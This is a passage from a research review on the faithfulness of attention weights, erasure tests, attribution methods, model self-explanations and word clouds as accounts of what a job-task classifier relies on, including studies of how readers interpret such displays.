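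Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help models keep track of context. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions hurt predictions more than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of 21 distances. To test whether attention was the reason, they added a constant to the scores of all such function words before the softmax, in every head and layer. The largest constant raised attention to function words by 16 to 24 percent. GPT-2 and a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters did not improve, a larger LLaMA showed early signs of harm, and in OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through what their hidden states contain and not through the attention they receive.

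Several limitations weaken this result. The average weight in OPT-1.3B rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131. The rise was confirmed for words five tokens away, but the effect on predictions was measured at distances of 40 to 90. The LLaMA models were run with only two random seeds. Extra attention may not help a model even if its normal attention is important. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, because the rest of the model had learned to work with different weights.

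### From film reviews to job tasks

The experiments differ in how close they come to a fine-tuned BERT that reads task statements of about 15 words.

| Study | Attention it tested | Texts closest to task statements |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and Wallace | One layer, mainly on recurrent networks | SST sentences, 19 tokens |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter | One layer on an LSTM | SST sentences, 19 tokens |
| Serrano and Smith | One or two layers on recurrent, convolutional or no encoders | Amazon reviews, 73 words |
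| Tutek and Šnajder | One layer on LSTMs one to three layers deep | SST sentences, 17 words |
| Chrysostomou and Aletras | One layer added to BERT and four other encoders | SST sentences, 20 words |
| Pruthi and colleagues | BERT's own heads, and simpler models | An SST sentence plus one from Wikipedia |
| Dangal and Shakya | The heads of generative transformers | Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens |

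The explanation for the recurrent results probably applies to BERT too, although the exact numbers don't. Different weights gave the same prediction in the recurrent models because the hidden states had shared information with one another. BERT's vectors also share information, as the measurements by Brunner and colleagues showed. BERT also has a residual connection, which the simpler models lack, that carries the classification token's earlier state past the last attention layer. The information already in that state therefore reaches the classifier regardless of the last layer's weights. Shuffling those weights should therefore often leave the label unchanged, though the rate needs measuring on the job-task model itself.

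There is little evidence in the SST results that attention is more reliable on short sentences, where the weight is spread over only about 15 words instead of 179. Equal weights lowered the LSTM's score by only 0.9 points on SST, and adversaries had more freedom to change the weights than on any other task. Tutek and Šnajder also found that changing the weights did more damage on longer texts.

The diabetes exception may be more relevant. If a single word such as "routine" nearly determines a task's label, attention may have to fall on it, and the cloud would then be a fair guide to that word. When the label depends on several phrases, as in "Record patient data and explain results to families", the experiments on recurrent models give less reason to trust the largest weight. Pruthi and colleagues' work applies most directly because it used BERT's own heads, but it shows only what a BERT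 classifier can do, not what an ordinary one does.

### What remains in dispute

Researchers disagree about the fair baseline for judging a change in attention. For each text, Jain and Wallace looked for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter require the alternative weights to come from a complete trained model and to differ by more than the weights of models that vary only in their random seeds. Tutek and Šnajder think this is too strict, because an adversary that has to copy all of the original's predictions, including its mistakes, is likely to use similar patterns in the data and so end up with similar attention. Pruthi and colleagues agree that weights no model produces are a poor test, but their own models do produce misleading weights, with almost no loss of accuracy.

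The other disagreement is over whether an explanation has to be unique. Suppose either "pallets" or "trucks" would be enough for a model to label a task Substitution. Wiegreffe and Pinter would accept attention weights that highlight only "trucks" as one valid explanation. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that view but think the model should highlight both words, because a reader who sees only "trucks" will conclude that "pallets" didn't matter. Tutek and Šnajder consider a model easier to interpret when its predictions change easily with its attention weights, because fewer explanations then fit each prediction.

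The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that their results should caution anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. They also accept that it is reasonable to require a unique explanation if the aim is to understand how the model gets from the words to the label. Xu and colleagues need to meet that requirement because they claim that attention weights show which words influence the label most. If very different weights would give the same label, a ranking of words by attention can't support that claim on its own, even if the top word is a good reason for the label.

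## Experiments that change the text

If a word matters to a label, removing it should change the model's output. An erasure test checks this by deleting or masking words and running the classifier again. Unlike the experiments that set attention weights to zero, this test changes only the input text, so it works for any classifier and any list of words, whether the list came from attention weights, word counts or a hunch.

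### Measuring the drop

The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes a single word and records how far the probability of the original label falls:

$$I(w)=p(\hat{y}\mid x)-p(\hat{y}\mid x_{-w})$$

Here $x$ is the statement, $\hat{y}$ is the label the model gave it, and $x_{-w}$ is the statement without the word $w$. A negative value means the word counted against the label, which an attention weight can't show.

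Leave-one-out misses words that can stand in for each other. If either "pallets" or "trucks" is enough for the model to choose Substitution, removing just one of them changes little, and both words look unimportant. The remedy is to remove several words together. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label, define two measures for a set of chosen words $r$:

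$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

The model gives its predicted label $j$ a probability of $m(x)_j$ on the full text. Comprehensiveness subtracts from this the probability without the chosen words, so a high score means that the prediction depended on them. Sufficiency instead subtracts the probability on the chosen words alone. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is better, because it means that those words are enough for the prediction.

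Suppose the classifier gives the task "Record patient data in the hospital system" a probability of 0.85 for Substitution. "Data record" and "using system" are prominent in the published word cloud for that label, so a reader would attribute the prediction to "record", "data" and "system". The table gives invented probabilities to illustrate what an erasure test might find.

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of Substitution | Drop from 0.85 |
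|---|---|---|
| Without "record" | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Without "data" | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Without "system" | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Without "patient" | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Without "hospital" | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Without "record", "data" and "system" | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Without "patient" and "hospital" | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Only "record", "data" and "system" | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Only "patient" and "hospital" | 0.79 | 0.06 |

The three cloud words have a comprehensiveness of 0.09 and a sufficiency of 0.33. Together, just two words, "patient" and "hospital", have a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a sufficiency of 0.06. This classifier may have learned that statements about patients and hospitals usually describe clerical work. Its label for this task is sensible and the cloud looks sensible too, but the same rule could lead it to label "Comfort patients in the hospital" as Substitution.

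A test on one statement is weak evidence about a whole cloud. A proper test would remove the cloud's largest words from every test statement that contains them. As a control, which Tan and Kok's test lacked, it would also remove the same number of other words. Such tests take little computing. Leave-one-out on 1,320 statements of 15 words takes about 21,000 runs of a small model. In *INTERPRETO*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) present a free software library that runs such tests on BERT-type classifiers, and they report that explaining one prediction usually takes seconds.

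### Texts with holes in them

The main objection to erasure tests is that they feed the model texts unlike anything in its training data. A classifier trained on whole sentences has not seen fragments like "record data system". If its probability for Substitution falls to 0.52, the three words may contain too little evidence, or the drop may come from the fragment's unfamiliar form. This problem affects sufficiency tests most because they leave the least text. Comparing word sets of equal size helps because the same number of words is removed each time, but removing some words damages a sentence more than removing others.

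One response is to retrain the model, as Hooker and colleagues did with image classifiers in a method called ROAR. They removed the features that an attribution method ranked highest, trained a new model on the altered data and measured how much accuracy it lost. Missing features are no longer unfamiliar input, because the new model was trained on data with the same gaps. But it is a different model, and it may have learned to use words that the original did not. If it stays accurate without "patient" and "hospital", the labels can be predicted without those words, but the original classifier may still have used them. DeYoung and colleagues test the existing model instead.

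Another reply is to prepare the classifier in advance by blanking out random words during its ordinary training. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence that this helps in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, where they tested an attribution method that blanks out words. With BERT, the placeholder for unknown words gave better results in almost all configurations than the mask token from BERT's original training, and deleting words did worse on average than masking them. They suspect that the unknown-word placeholder worked better because the classifier had encountered it during fine-tuning, but not the mask token. This approach has to be planned before training, so Xu and colleagues would have to retrain their classifier, and the new one might rely on more words than the one that produced the published labels.

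Researchers can also fade words instead of removing them. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, trained a second network to multiply each token's vector by a number between 0 and 1. Their classifier sorts DNA sequences into four broad groups of organisms. Its accuracy was 99.1 percent on full sequences and 98.4 percent on faded ones, but only 76.4 percent when they rounded every number to 0 or 1. The rounding may have destroyed information or produced inputs that the model handles badly, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The results also may not apply to prose, which is very different from DNA.

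A classifier should give every label roughly equal probability when the input is blank, but some models don't. If the job-task classifier gives an empty statement a 60 percent chance of Complementarity, its predictions will shift towards Complementarity as words are removed, whichever words they are. Running the classifier on a blank statement is quick and should come before any erasure test.

### Keeping the same amount of text

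In 2024, Zhao and Shan introduced a newer family of "soft" tests, which zero out words at random, using each word's attribution score as its chance of being kept. These tests use all of an attribution method's scores instead of only the top few. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in them. A method with higher average scores keeps more of the text, which by itself makes the model's output change less.

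Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so that 1.5 words are kept on average. If another method gives the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, the average falls to 1.07 words, although the ranking is the same. The first method would probably look better at picking words that are enough for the prediction.

The effect can be large. With a Llama model on film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention weights kept 17. Random scores got 0.132 on the soft version of sufficiency, where higher is better, and the best of the six established methods in that comparison got 0.089.

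Huang and Chan's solution is to raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average survival rate matches a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $m$ is the number of words. They repeat the test for targets from 5 to 95 percent and summarise the results as the area under the curve. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but the texts are still unnatural because, as Huang and Chan acknowledge, the model receives sentences with zeroed-out words.

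### How attention compares with other methods

Erasure tests can compare attention weights with methods designed for attribution, such as those based on gradients. The gradient of a prediction contains one number for every entry of a word's vector, and researchers have to combine these numbers into one score for the word. The score depends on how they combine them. For example, if a word's gradient has the entries 3 and −3, their average is 0 but the gradient's length is 4.24.

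Integrated gradients start from a baseline $b$, such as a text made of mask tokens, and move towards the real input $x$ in $m$ small steps, averaging the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i}f\left(b+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)$$

LIME makes many copies of a text with random words blanked out, records the classifier's predictions and fits a linear model to them. The weights of the linear model are the word scores.

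SHAP estimates Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Suppose the probability of Substitution is 0.30 for a blank text, 0.60 for "load" alone, 0.50 for "trucks" alone and 0.90 for both. "Load" adds 0.30 to the blank text and 0.40 to "trucks", so its value is the average, 0.35. "Trucks" gets 0.25 by the same reasoning. The two values add up to 0.60, the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.90.

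DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, simple gradients and LIME on a model with a recurrent network and an attention layer on top of BERT. They removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens in each method's ranking and averaged the resulting drops. A higher average is better.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
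| Film reviews | 774 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Fact checking | 327 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Reading comprehension | 303 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Common-sense questions | 28 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| Natural language inference | 16 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention came last of the three methods on every dataset, and on four of the five it barely beat a random order. On the inference task, whose texts are about as long as task statements, the words with the most attention were less sufficient than random ones (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better). LIME's lead should be discounted somewhat, because LIME learns from texts with missing words and the test also removes words.

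Attention did better at matching the passages people had marked, beating gradients and LIME on film reviews, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. DeYoung and colleagues take this as support for earlier findings that attention can be plausible without being faithful. On the short inference texts, though, LIME also matched people's choices best.

Huang and Chan's 2026 comparison found weaker support for every method it tested, including attention and several gradient methods, on Llama and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters. All the methods beat random scores on average when the test kept high-scoring words, but the results were mixed when it removed them. On SST-2, the two-label version of the film-review sentences, removing the words that any established method scored highly did no more damage than removing words by random scores, on either model. Attention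 did clearly less damage than random scores on one of them (0.336 against 0.466). A fine-tuned BERT could behave differently, because these are generative models that answer a prompt, but the result is a reason for caution with short texts.

In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) multiply attention weights by their gradients and use Shapley values to divide the result among the words. Their method sets negative gradients to zero, so it can't show that "children" counted against Substitution.

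### Tests with a known answer

All these comparisons are limited because nobody knows which words the model really used. Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by planting a shortcut in the data. They added artificial tokens to copies of real texts and set the labels according to a rule. In the simplest version, one token always meant a positive label and another a negative one. In a second version, a token counted only if another special token was also present. In a third, both tokens always appeared and their order determined the label.

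The altered training sets were 20 percent larger than the originals. To confirm that a model had learned the rule, Bastings and colleagues gave it new texts in which only the planted tokens predicted the label. BERT trained on the altered data got at least 99.7 percent right, while models trained on the original data got 50 percent, the same as guessing. The planted tokens therefore must have driven these predictions, and a good attribution method should rank them highest.

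The table shows the share of top-ranked places that each method gave to planted tokens for BERT on SST-2, where texts average 20 tokens. Only the top place counts for the single-token rule, and the top two count for the others.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, by average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
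| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| LIME, 3,000 blanked copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The length of the gradient, which some researchers had dismissed as too crude, found the planted tokens almost every time. Averaging the same gradients missed them more than half the time. Integrated gradients, a more sophisticated method, went from fair to very poor when only the baseline changed. The ranking of methods also depends on the model. In a recurrent network, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut, while the length of the gradient did badly on the two-token rules.

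Bastings and colleagues tested gradient length only on artificial tokens, with one training run per model, so their results don't establish it as the true measure of what BERT uses. A real shortcut, such as GPT-4's preference for certain phrases, may be weaker and spread over many words. Gradient length also has no sign, so it can't show whether a word counts for or against a label. The experiment can't rank attention weights or SHAP because it didn't test them.

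However, the design would suit the job-task clouds well. Researchers could add two made-up tokens, whose order determines the label, to extra copies of the task statements. They would then train the classifier, check that it had learned the rule and draw the clouds by the usual method. Both tokens would occur equally often under every label involved, so word counts could not distinguish the labels. If the attention clouds didn't show the tokens either, their method would have missed something the classifier was known to use.

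A good result would apply only to the model that passed the test. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) fine-tuned a legal version of BERT with and without an extra training term meant to reduce stereotypes. Accuracy and fairness stayed the same, but the words that SHAP ranked highest became less sufficient for the model's predictions in all five training runs. A control with shuffled word pairs had the same effect. Because explanation quality can change even when accuracy doesn't, a retrained classifier needs a new test.

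Sarpong and Commey describe a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. In SHAP, for example, someone has to decide how to represent an absent word. Filling the gap with random words generally gives different values from filling it with words that fit the rest of the sentence.

### Learning to pick the words people pick

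Because of these difficulties, some researchers no longer aim for faithfulness. *Learning to Explain* argues that erasure tests create unnatural texts, that a model can use other words when the important ones are removed, and that the tests become circular without a known correct answer to compare against. It recommends plausibility as a more principled standard for high-stakes uses, where people have to understand the explanation.

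The paper's network, ExpNet, predicts which words people would mark as reasons. For each token, its input is the attention to and from the classification token in each of the twelve heads of BERT's last layer, which gives 24 numbers. It was trained on two tasks and tested on another. On SST-2, its F1 against human choices was 0.398, compared with 0.347 for LIME, 0.330 for SHAP, 0.327 for raw attention and 0.287 for integrated gradients.

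The study itself has some weaknesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, marked the training words for two of the three tasks, though people marked the test sets. On the task of spotting ungrammatical sentences, marking words at random scored 0.387 and beat all twelve established methods, the best of which scored 0.356. The study also trained and tested ExpNet only on texts that BERT had labelled correctly, but an auditor most needs explanations for the texts that BERT labelled incorrectly.

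The main reply is that ExpNet predicts which words people would mark as reasons for a label, which may not be the words the classifier relied on. Suppose the job-task classifier chose Substitution because of the word "scrutinizing", which it had learned from GPT-4's paraphrases. Nobody would mark that word as a reason, so the training would penalise ExpNet for highlighting it. The better ExpNet learned its task, the more likely it would be to hide the fault. The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that the output reflects how annotators reason and is not ground truth, though that may be all a worker wants from a highlighted task description.

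### Edits that keep the sentence whole

A counterfactual edit avoids the problem of missing words by changing a statement into another ordinary statement. Before running the classifier, experts decide whether the edit should change the label. Three kinds of edit would test most of what matters in a task statement:

| Edit | Original | Edited | Label should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the object, keep the verb | "Assess invoices for errors" | "Assess children for signs of neglect" | change |
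| Swap the occupation's vocabulary | "Record patient data in the hospital system" | "Record customer data in the bank's system" | stay |
| Keep the meaning, change the wording | "Record patient data in the hospital system" | "Type patients' details into the hospital database" | stay |

A classifier that labels tasks by their verbs would fail the first edit. The invented classifier that relied on "patient" and "hospital" would probably fail the second, and its word cloud would not have revealed the problem. The third edit should catch a classifier that depends on particular phrases.

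Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase statements partly to make the classifier more robust to different wordings, but they don't report testing whether a statement and its paraphrase get the same label. Their paraphrases would be poor material for that test, because the classifier has probably trained on many of them. The test needs new paraphrases, preferably written by people or a different language model, of statements that the classifier has never seen in any version.

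The result would be two percentages: how often the label changed when it should have stayed the same, and how often it stayed the same when it should have changed. With 200 pairs and 30 wrong changes, the error rate would be 15 percent, give or take 5 points. Retraining the classifier from another random starting point would also change some labels, and the rate of those changes is a useful baseline.

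Edits have limits too. Replacing "customer" with "patient" changes more than the industry, so a changed label doesn't always identify the cause. Experts may also disagree about the right label, especially when choosing between Complementarity and a neighbouring category. Finally, an edit can only test a suspicion that somebody already has. Word counts and attribution methods can suggest words to test, even if they don't accurately show what the classifier relied on.

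### Occupations predicted from biographies

The closest precedent is *Bias in Bios*, a study of gender bias in classifiers that predict occupations. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, removed the opening sentence of each, which names the occupation, and trained three classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. One classifier used only which words were present, another averaged word vectors, and the third was a recurrent network with an attention layer.

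Given part of Bill Gates's biography, the network predicted "software engineer", and the printed attention map shows very large weights on "software" and "architect". Nothing in the map suggests that gender affects such predictions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from biographies, swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she", and left everything else unchanged. The predicted occupation changed for 4.6 percent of biographies with the recurrent network, 5.5 percent with the word-presence model and 12.2 percent with the averaged vectors. An occupation classifier should give the same answer for a man and a woman with otherwise identical biographies, so each of these changes is a fault.

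The word-presence model recognised 71 percent of male surgeons but only 54.5 percent of female ones. Women made up 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test set and 11.6 percent of those the model correctly identified, so using it in recruitment would worsen an existing imbalance. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) reports the same kind of gap for surgeons in a later classifier fine-tuned on these biographies.

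De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from all the biographies and trained the classifiers again. Overall accuracy stayed roughly the same, although swapping the gender words had already changed thousands of the original classifiers' predictions. Retraining can therefore miss a classifier's reliance on words that it uses but doesn't need for overall accuracy.

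Removing the words narrowed the gaps between men and women but did not close them. The remaining words still indicated gender. On a balanced sample, a new classifier correctly identified the subject's gender from the cleaned biographies 68.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the recurrent network, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its gender gap in accuracy fell only from 0.82 to 0.74.

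To find the words responsible, De-Arteaga and colleagues added up the attention weights for each word in a network trained to predict gender, much as in the recipe for a word cloud. The words with the highest totals were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The occupation network put more attention on "women" when it was trained without pronouns and names. They conclude that the occupation network probably used such words as substitutes for gender.

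That is a sensible hypothesis and a good use of attention weights, but they didn't test it by removing or swapping "women" in the biographies. Their results also give reason to be cautious about the weights, because a large weight can fall on a word that played no part in training the classifier. When "she" appeared in a test biography, the network trained without that word put much more attention on it than the network trained with it. They attribute this to the word vectors, which came from a much larger body of text and already linked "she" to other female words.

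Brandl and colleagues later used the same biographies to study whether fairer models also have better explanations. According to El Kacemi and colleagues' summary of that study, fairness and explanation quality were largely unrelated.

For job tasks, the equivalent of the pronouns would be words that identify an industry or a source without describing what the worker does. If "hospital" is deleted from every statement, the classifier might still infer the industry from "ward", "clinic" and "nurse", so finding no change after removing one suspicious word doesn't show that the classifier isn't relying on the industry. Swapping the whole vocabulary at once, as in the bank example, is a stronger test.

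### Asking a language model for its reasons

Researchers who label tasks today may use a large language model instead of BERT and prompt it for a written reason along with the label. A sentence such as "This is routine data entry with no patient contact" is easier to read than a word cloud, and it can mention context and word order. But the model generates the reason the same way it generates any other text, so the reason may not describe how the model arrived at the label.

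In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to classify texts and then name the single most important word. In a separate session, they replaced that word with a redaction marker and asked for the label again. They counted the explanation as faithful if the label changed, which happened in only 12 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the model and the task.

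Those figures sound worse than they are, because many labels don't depend on any single word. Doi and colleagues also used leave-one-out to find the word with the most influence on each prediction. On a sample of tweets labelled by sentiment, redacting that word changed the label in 34 percent of cases for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. Redacting the words that the models themselves named changed it in 12 and 13 percent. The models' choices therefore changed the label less than half as often, but even the leave-one-out choices left most labels unchanged.

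The models also struggled when Doi and colleagues asked them to flip their own label by changing one word in the text, succeeding in 5 to 30 percent of cases. Training on examples built from the leave-one-out results helped in most settings. The larger model's success at flipping its sentiment labels rose from 30 to 60 percent, and training a model to name important words also made it better at editing. On one of the three tasks, though, the smaller model got worse at naming the important word after training.

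Tulu-2 is based on Llama 2, a model from 2023, so the percentages may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026. The study also tested single words and small edits, not free-text reasons. For longer written reasoning, Doi and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, who checked whether a model's reasoning steps reveal the biases that affected its answer. Doi and colleagues group this work with the studies that found that models' explanations of themselves are often unfaithful.

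A written reason can at least imply which edits to the text should change the label. If a model labels "Record patient data in the hospital system" as Substitution because the task involves "no patient contact", then "Interview patients and record their answers in the hospital system" should get a different label, or at least a lower probability of Substitution. Changing "hospital" to "bank" should make no difference, since the reason doesn't mention the industry. Repeating this over a few hundred statements would show how often the stated reasons predict the model's response to the edits.

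A model's written reasons apply only to that model. If asked why BERT labelled a task as Substitution, a chatbot gives its own opinion about the task, because it has no access to BERT's calculation. Its answer may well be a good argument for the label, even if BERT chose the label because of the word "hospital".

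## What readers conclude from word clouds and highlighted words

Most people who see a published word cloud can't test the classifier behind it, so they judge from the largest words whether the labels seem reasonable. Several experiments have measured how well people read numbers and themes from word clouds and how they interpret words that a program has highlighted as important.

### Reading numbers from the size of words

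Maurits, Boers and Knevel (2022), in *Lifting the Fog on Word Clouds*, surveyed 234 people, most of them rheumatologists, academic lawyers or epidemiologists. The survey used eight word clouds of only five words each. It gave the frequency of the middle word as 60, and participants estimated the frequencies of the other four. In four of the clouds, the height of the letters was proportional to the word's frequency, as in most word-cloud software, while in the other four, the area of the whole word was proportional to its frequency.

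When letter height showed frequency, participants overestimated how steeply frequency rose from word to word by about 20 percent on average. The error was about 10 percent when all the words had five letters and 35 percent when the more frequent words were also longer. Individual estimates varied widely. Scaling by area, meant to correct for the extra space that large words take up, made the estimates worse, and participants saw only about a third of the true rise on average.

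Results for the hardest cloud suggest that readers judge a word's frequency by the height of its letters. In that cloud, the words rose in frequency from 18 to 102 but also grew from two letters to ten, so scaling them by area left all the letters at nearly the same height. The paper reports that 142 people saw no difference in frequency, although elsewhere it counts only 14 such answers across the whole survey.

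Maurits and colleagues conclude that word clouds are "unsuitable for serious scientific communication". That is harsher than their average results for ordinary clouds suggest, and they didn't test any other kind of chart. But their clouds were unusually easy to read, with horizontal words in order of size and a number to start from. Readers would probably do worse with dozens of scattered words and no number.

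Alexander, Chang and colleagues (2018) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding*. Their participants compared font sizes well enough to cast doubt on some of the criticism, but many became much less accurate when a word's width disagreed with its font size. In the published Substitution cloud, "machinery operate" has 17 characters and "trucks load" has 11, so at the same font size the first would be about 50% wider.

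Readers also have to know what size stands for. Hearst, Pedersen and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of Semantically Grouped Word Cloud Designs*, cite a survey of 4,306 users of Wordle, a website for making word clouds. About half didn't understand what font size meant, and many thought the arbitrary colours had a meaning. In the running case, Xu and colleagues don't explain what size means.

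### Finding words and themes

How well a word cloud works depends on the reader's task. *Taking Word Clouds Apart* (Felix, Franconeri and Bertini, 2017) compared font size with colour intensity, bars and circles in four online experiments.

- **Comparing two values (60 people).** Participants estimated how much larger one word's value was than another's. Bars and circles gave more accurate answers than font size or colour, and scattered words did worse than words in columns.
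- **Finding a given word among 50 (60 people).** Font size and colour were faster than bars and circles by about 1.2 seconds, mainly because words with large values stood out.
- **Matching 24 keywords to a medical specialty (150 people).** Participants had ten seconds and four options. No way of showing the values was clearly better, and plain printed numbers did about as well as the rest.
- **Discovering themes (150 people).** Participants studied keywords from complaints about doctors for 30 seconds, then described the problems from memory. They found between 55 and 75 percent of the four themes. A plain display of the words, with no values shown, did no worse than the others.

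In the last experiment, people noticed a theme more often when its words were large. A reader of the job-task clouds could easily miss a theme in the small words, such as a phrase that GPT-4 overuses.

Hearst and colleagues tested whether arranging words by meaning helps people identify the categories behind them. They showed participants 25 words that were clues to five hidden categories. For example, "menu", "waiter", "dishes", "tablecloth" and "bill" pointed to "restaurant". Participants had 15 seconds to name as many categories as they could. The table gives the average number named in two experiments, with 53 and 48 people.

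| Layout | 53 people | 48 people |
|---|---|---|
| Columns, one colour per category | 3.42 | 3.45 |
| Cloud grouped by category, one colour per category | not tested | 3.32 |
| Scattered cloud, one colour per category | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| Scattered cloud, all black | 1.54 | not tested |

Eye tracking with ten people showed why columns helped. With columns, their eyes moved within a category about twice as often as between categories, while in a scattered cloud they moved between categories about four times as often as within one. The categories were easy to guess and clearly distinct, so the gain could be smaller for overlapping labels like Complementarity and Negligibility. Better grouping also only makes the themes in the words easier to see, which would mislead readers if the classifier relied on something else.

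Authors often expect readers to use word clouds for tasks that clouds support poorly. In the survey of published clouds by Hicke and colleagues, the most common task was finding the largest words, which clouds make easy. But in 58 percent of the documents, readers also had to find groups of related words, and only 7 percent used the position of words to show a quality such as theme. About a fifth required comparing several clouds, which Hicke and colleagues suspect is hard for readers. The argument in the running case depends on both grouping words and comparing clouds, because readers have to recognise themes and see that they differ between labels.

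### Misreading highlighted words

Many researchers explain a single prediction by colouring its words, with stronger colour for more important words. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read the colours correctly. They showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from reviews and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one word in each had been to the model. For "Great Service, Thanks Don", the question might be about "Don". The colours were random, so any pattern in the 7,500 ratings that the colours couldn't explain had to come from the readers or the display.

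Participants rated short words lower and words with strong positive or negative feeling higher. Capital letters, grammatical role and sentence length also affected the ratings. The effect of word length appeared again in a German fact-checking task and in a version with real attribution scores. It disappeared when bar charts replaced the colours. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the same effects of word length, capital letters and grammatical role in Wikipedia sentences.

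The effect of emotional words is the most relevant to the job-task clouds. The workers thought the model was judging whether reviews were positive or negative, and they would have used emotional words to judge that themselves. This result fits what Schuff and colleagues suspected beforehand, that readers would project their own reasoning onto the model. Readers of a Negligibility cloud could likewise give "children care" more importance than its size indicates because it matches their own reason for the label.

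### Sensible highlights that miss the influential word

People can also approve of highlights that poorly reflect what the model used. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) studied a recurrent network that predicts how one party in a sentence feels about another. They trained a second version with an extra penalty for attention that differed from the words human annotators had marked as expressing the feeling.

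They then took news sentences that both versions had classified correctly and showed online workers each version's attention. In about 700 judgements, the workers found the trained attention sensible 93.3 percent of the time and the ordinary attention 87.9 percent. The workers preferred the trained attention in 34.7 percent of comparisons and the ordinary attention in 18.0 percent, and the rest were ties.

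To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues used a leave-one-out test to find the most influential word $i$. They then added up the attention on all the words ranked above it:

$$M=\sum_{j:\,\alpha_j>\alpha_i}\alpha_j$$

A ranking that put the most influential word first would score 0. The trained attention scored 0.688 on the news sentences, worse than the 0.5 that Zhong and colleagues expected from a random baseline. On average, the most influential word ranked about 17th.

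The random baseline is too strict, though. Suppose four words have weights of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and each is equally likely to be the most influential. The possible scores are 0, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95, which average 0.625. Attention unrelated to influence could therefore easily score above 0.5. The result shows that the attention people found sensible was a poor guide to the most influential word, but not that it was worse than guessing.

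Plausible attention can also be faithful. In a second set of sentences, about whether one thing helps or harms another, the same training lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.10 when the model was right, and the most influential word moved from about eighth place to second. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the training worked there because the annotators had marked fewer than two words per sentence on average. In the news sentences, they had marked longer phrases, some of which included words the model didn't need.

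In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) tried similar training on restaurant reviews, hate-speech posts and natural language inference. Training on people's marks brought attention closer to those marks on all three tasks but reduced accuracy somewhat on the inference task. Adding recurrent layers made the match worse with every training method they used. In preliminary experiments with models like BERT, they saw "little hope" of finding a single layer or head with plausible attention.

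They measured plausibility as overlap with the annotators' marks, without asking readers what they thought of the highlights. As with ExpNet, a good match doesn't show which words the model relied on.

The same study found that nouns, verbs and adjectives made up 73 percent of the words people marked in the inference data and more than half in the other two datasets. This helps explain why a word cloud looks more sensible without function words.

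### When readers already agree with the labels

Many readers of the job-task clouds already believe that loading trucks is routine and looking after children is not. When they see "trucks load" under Substitution and "children care" among the less automatable tasks, the clouds confirm what they think. But those phrases would be prominent under the same labels even if the model had relied on other features of the statements.

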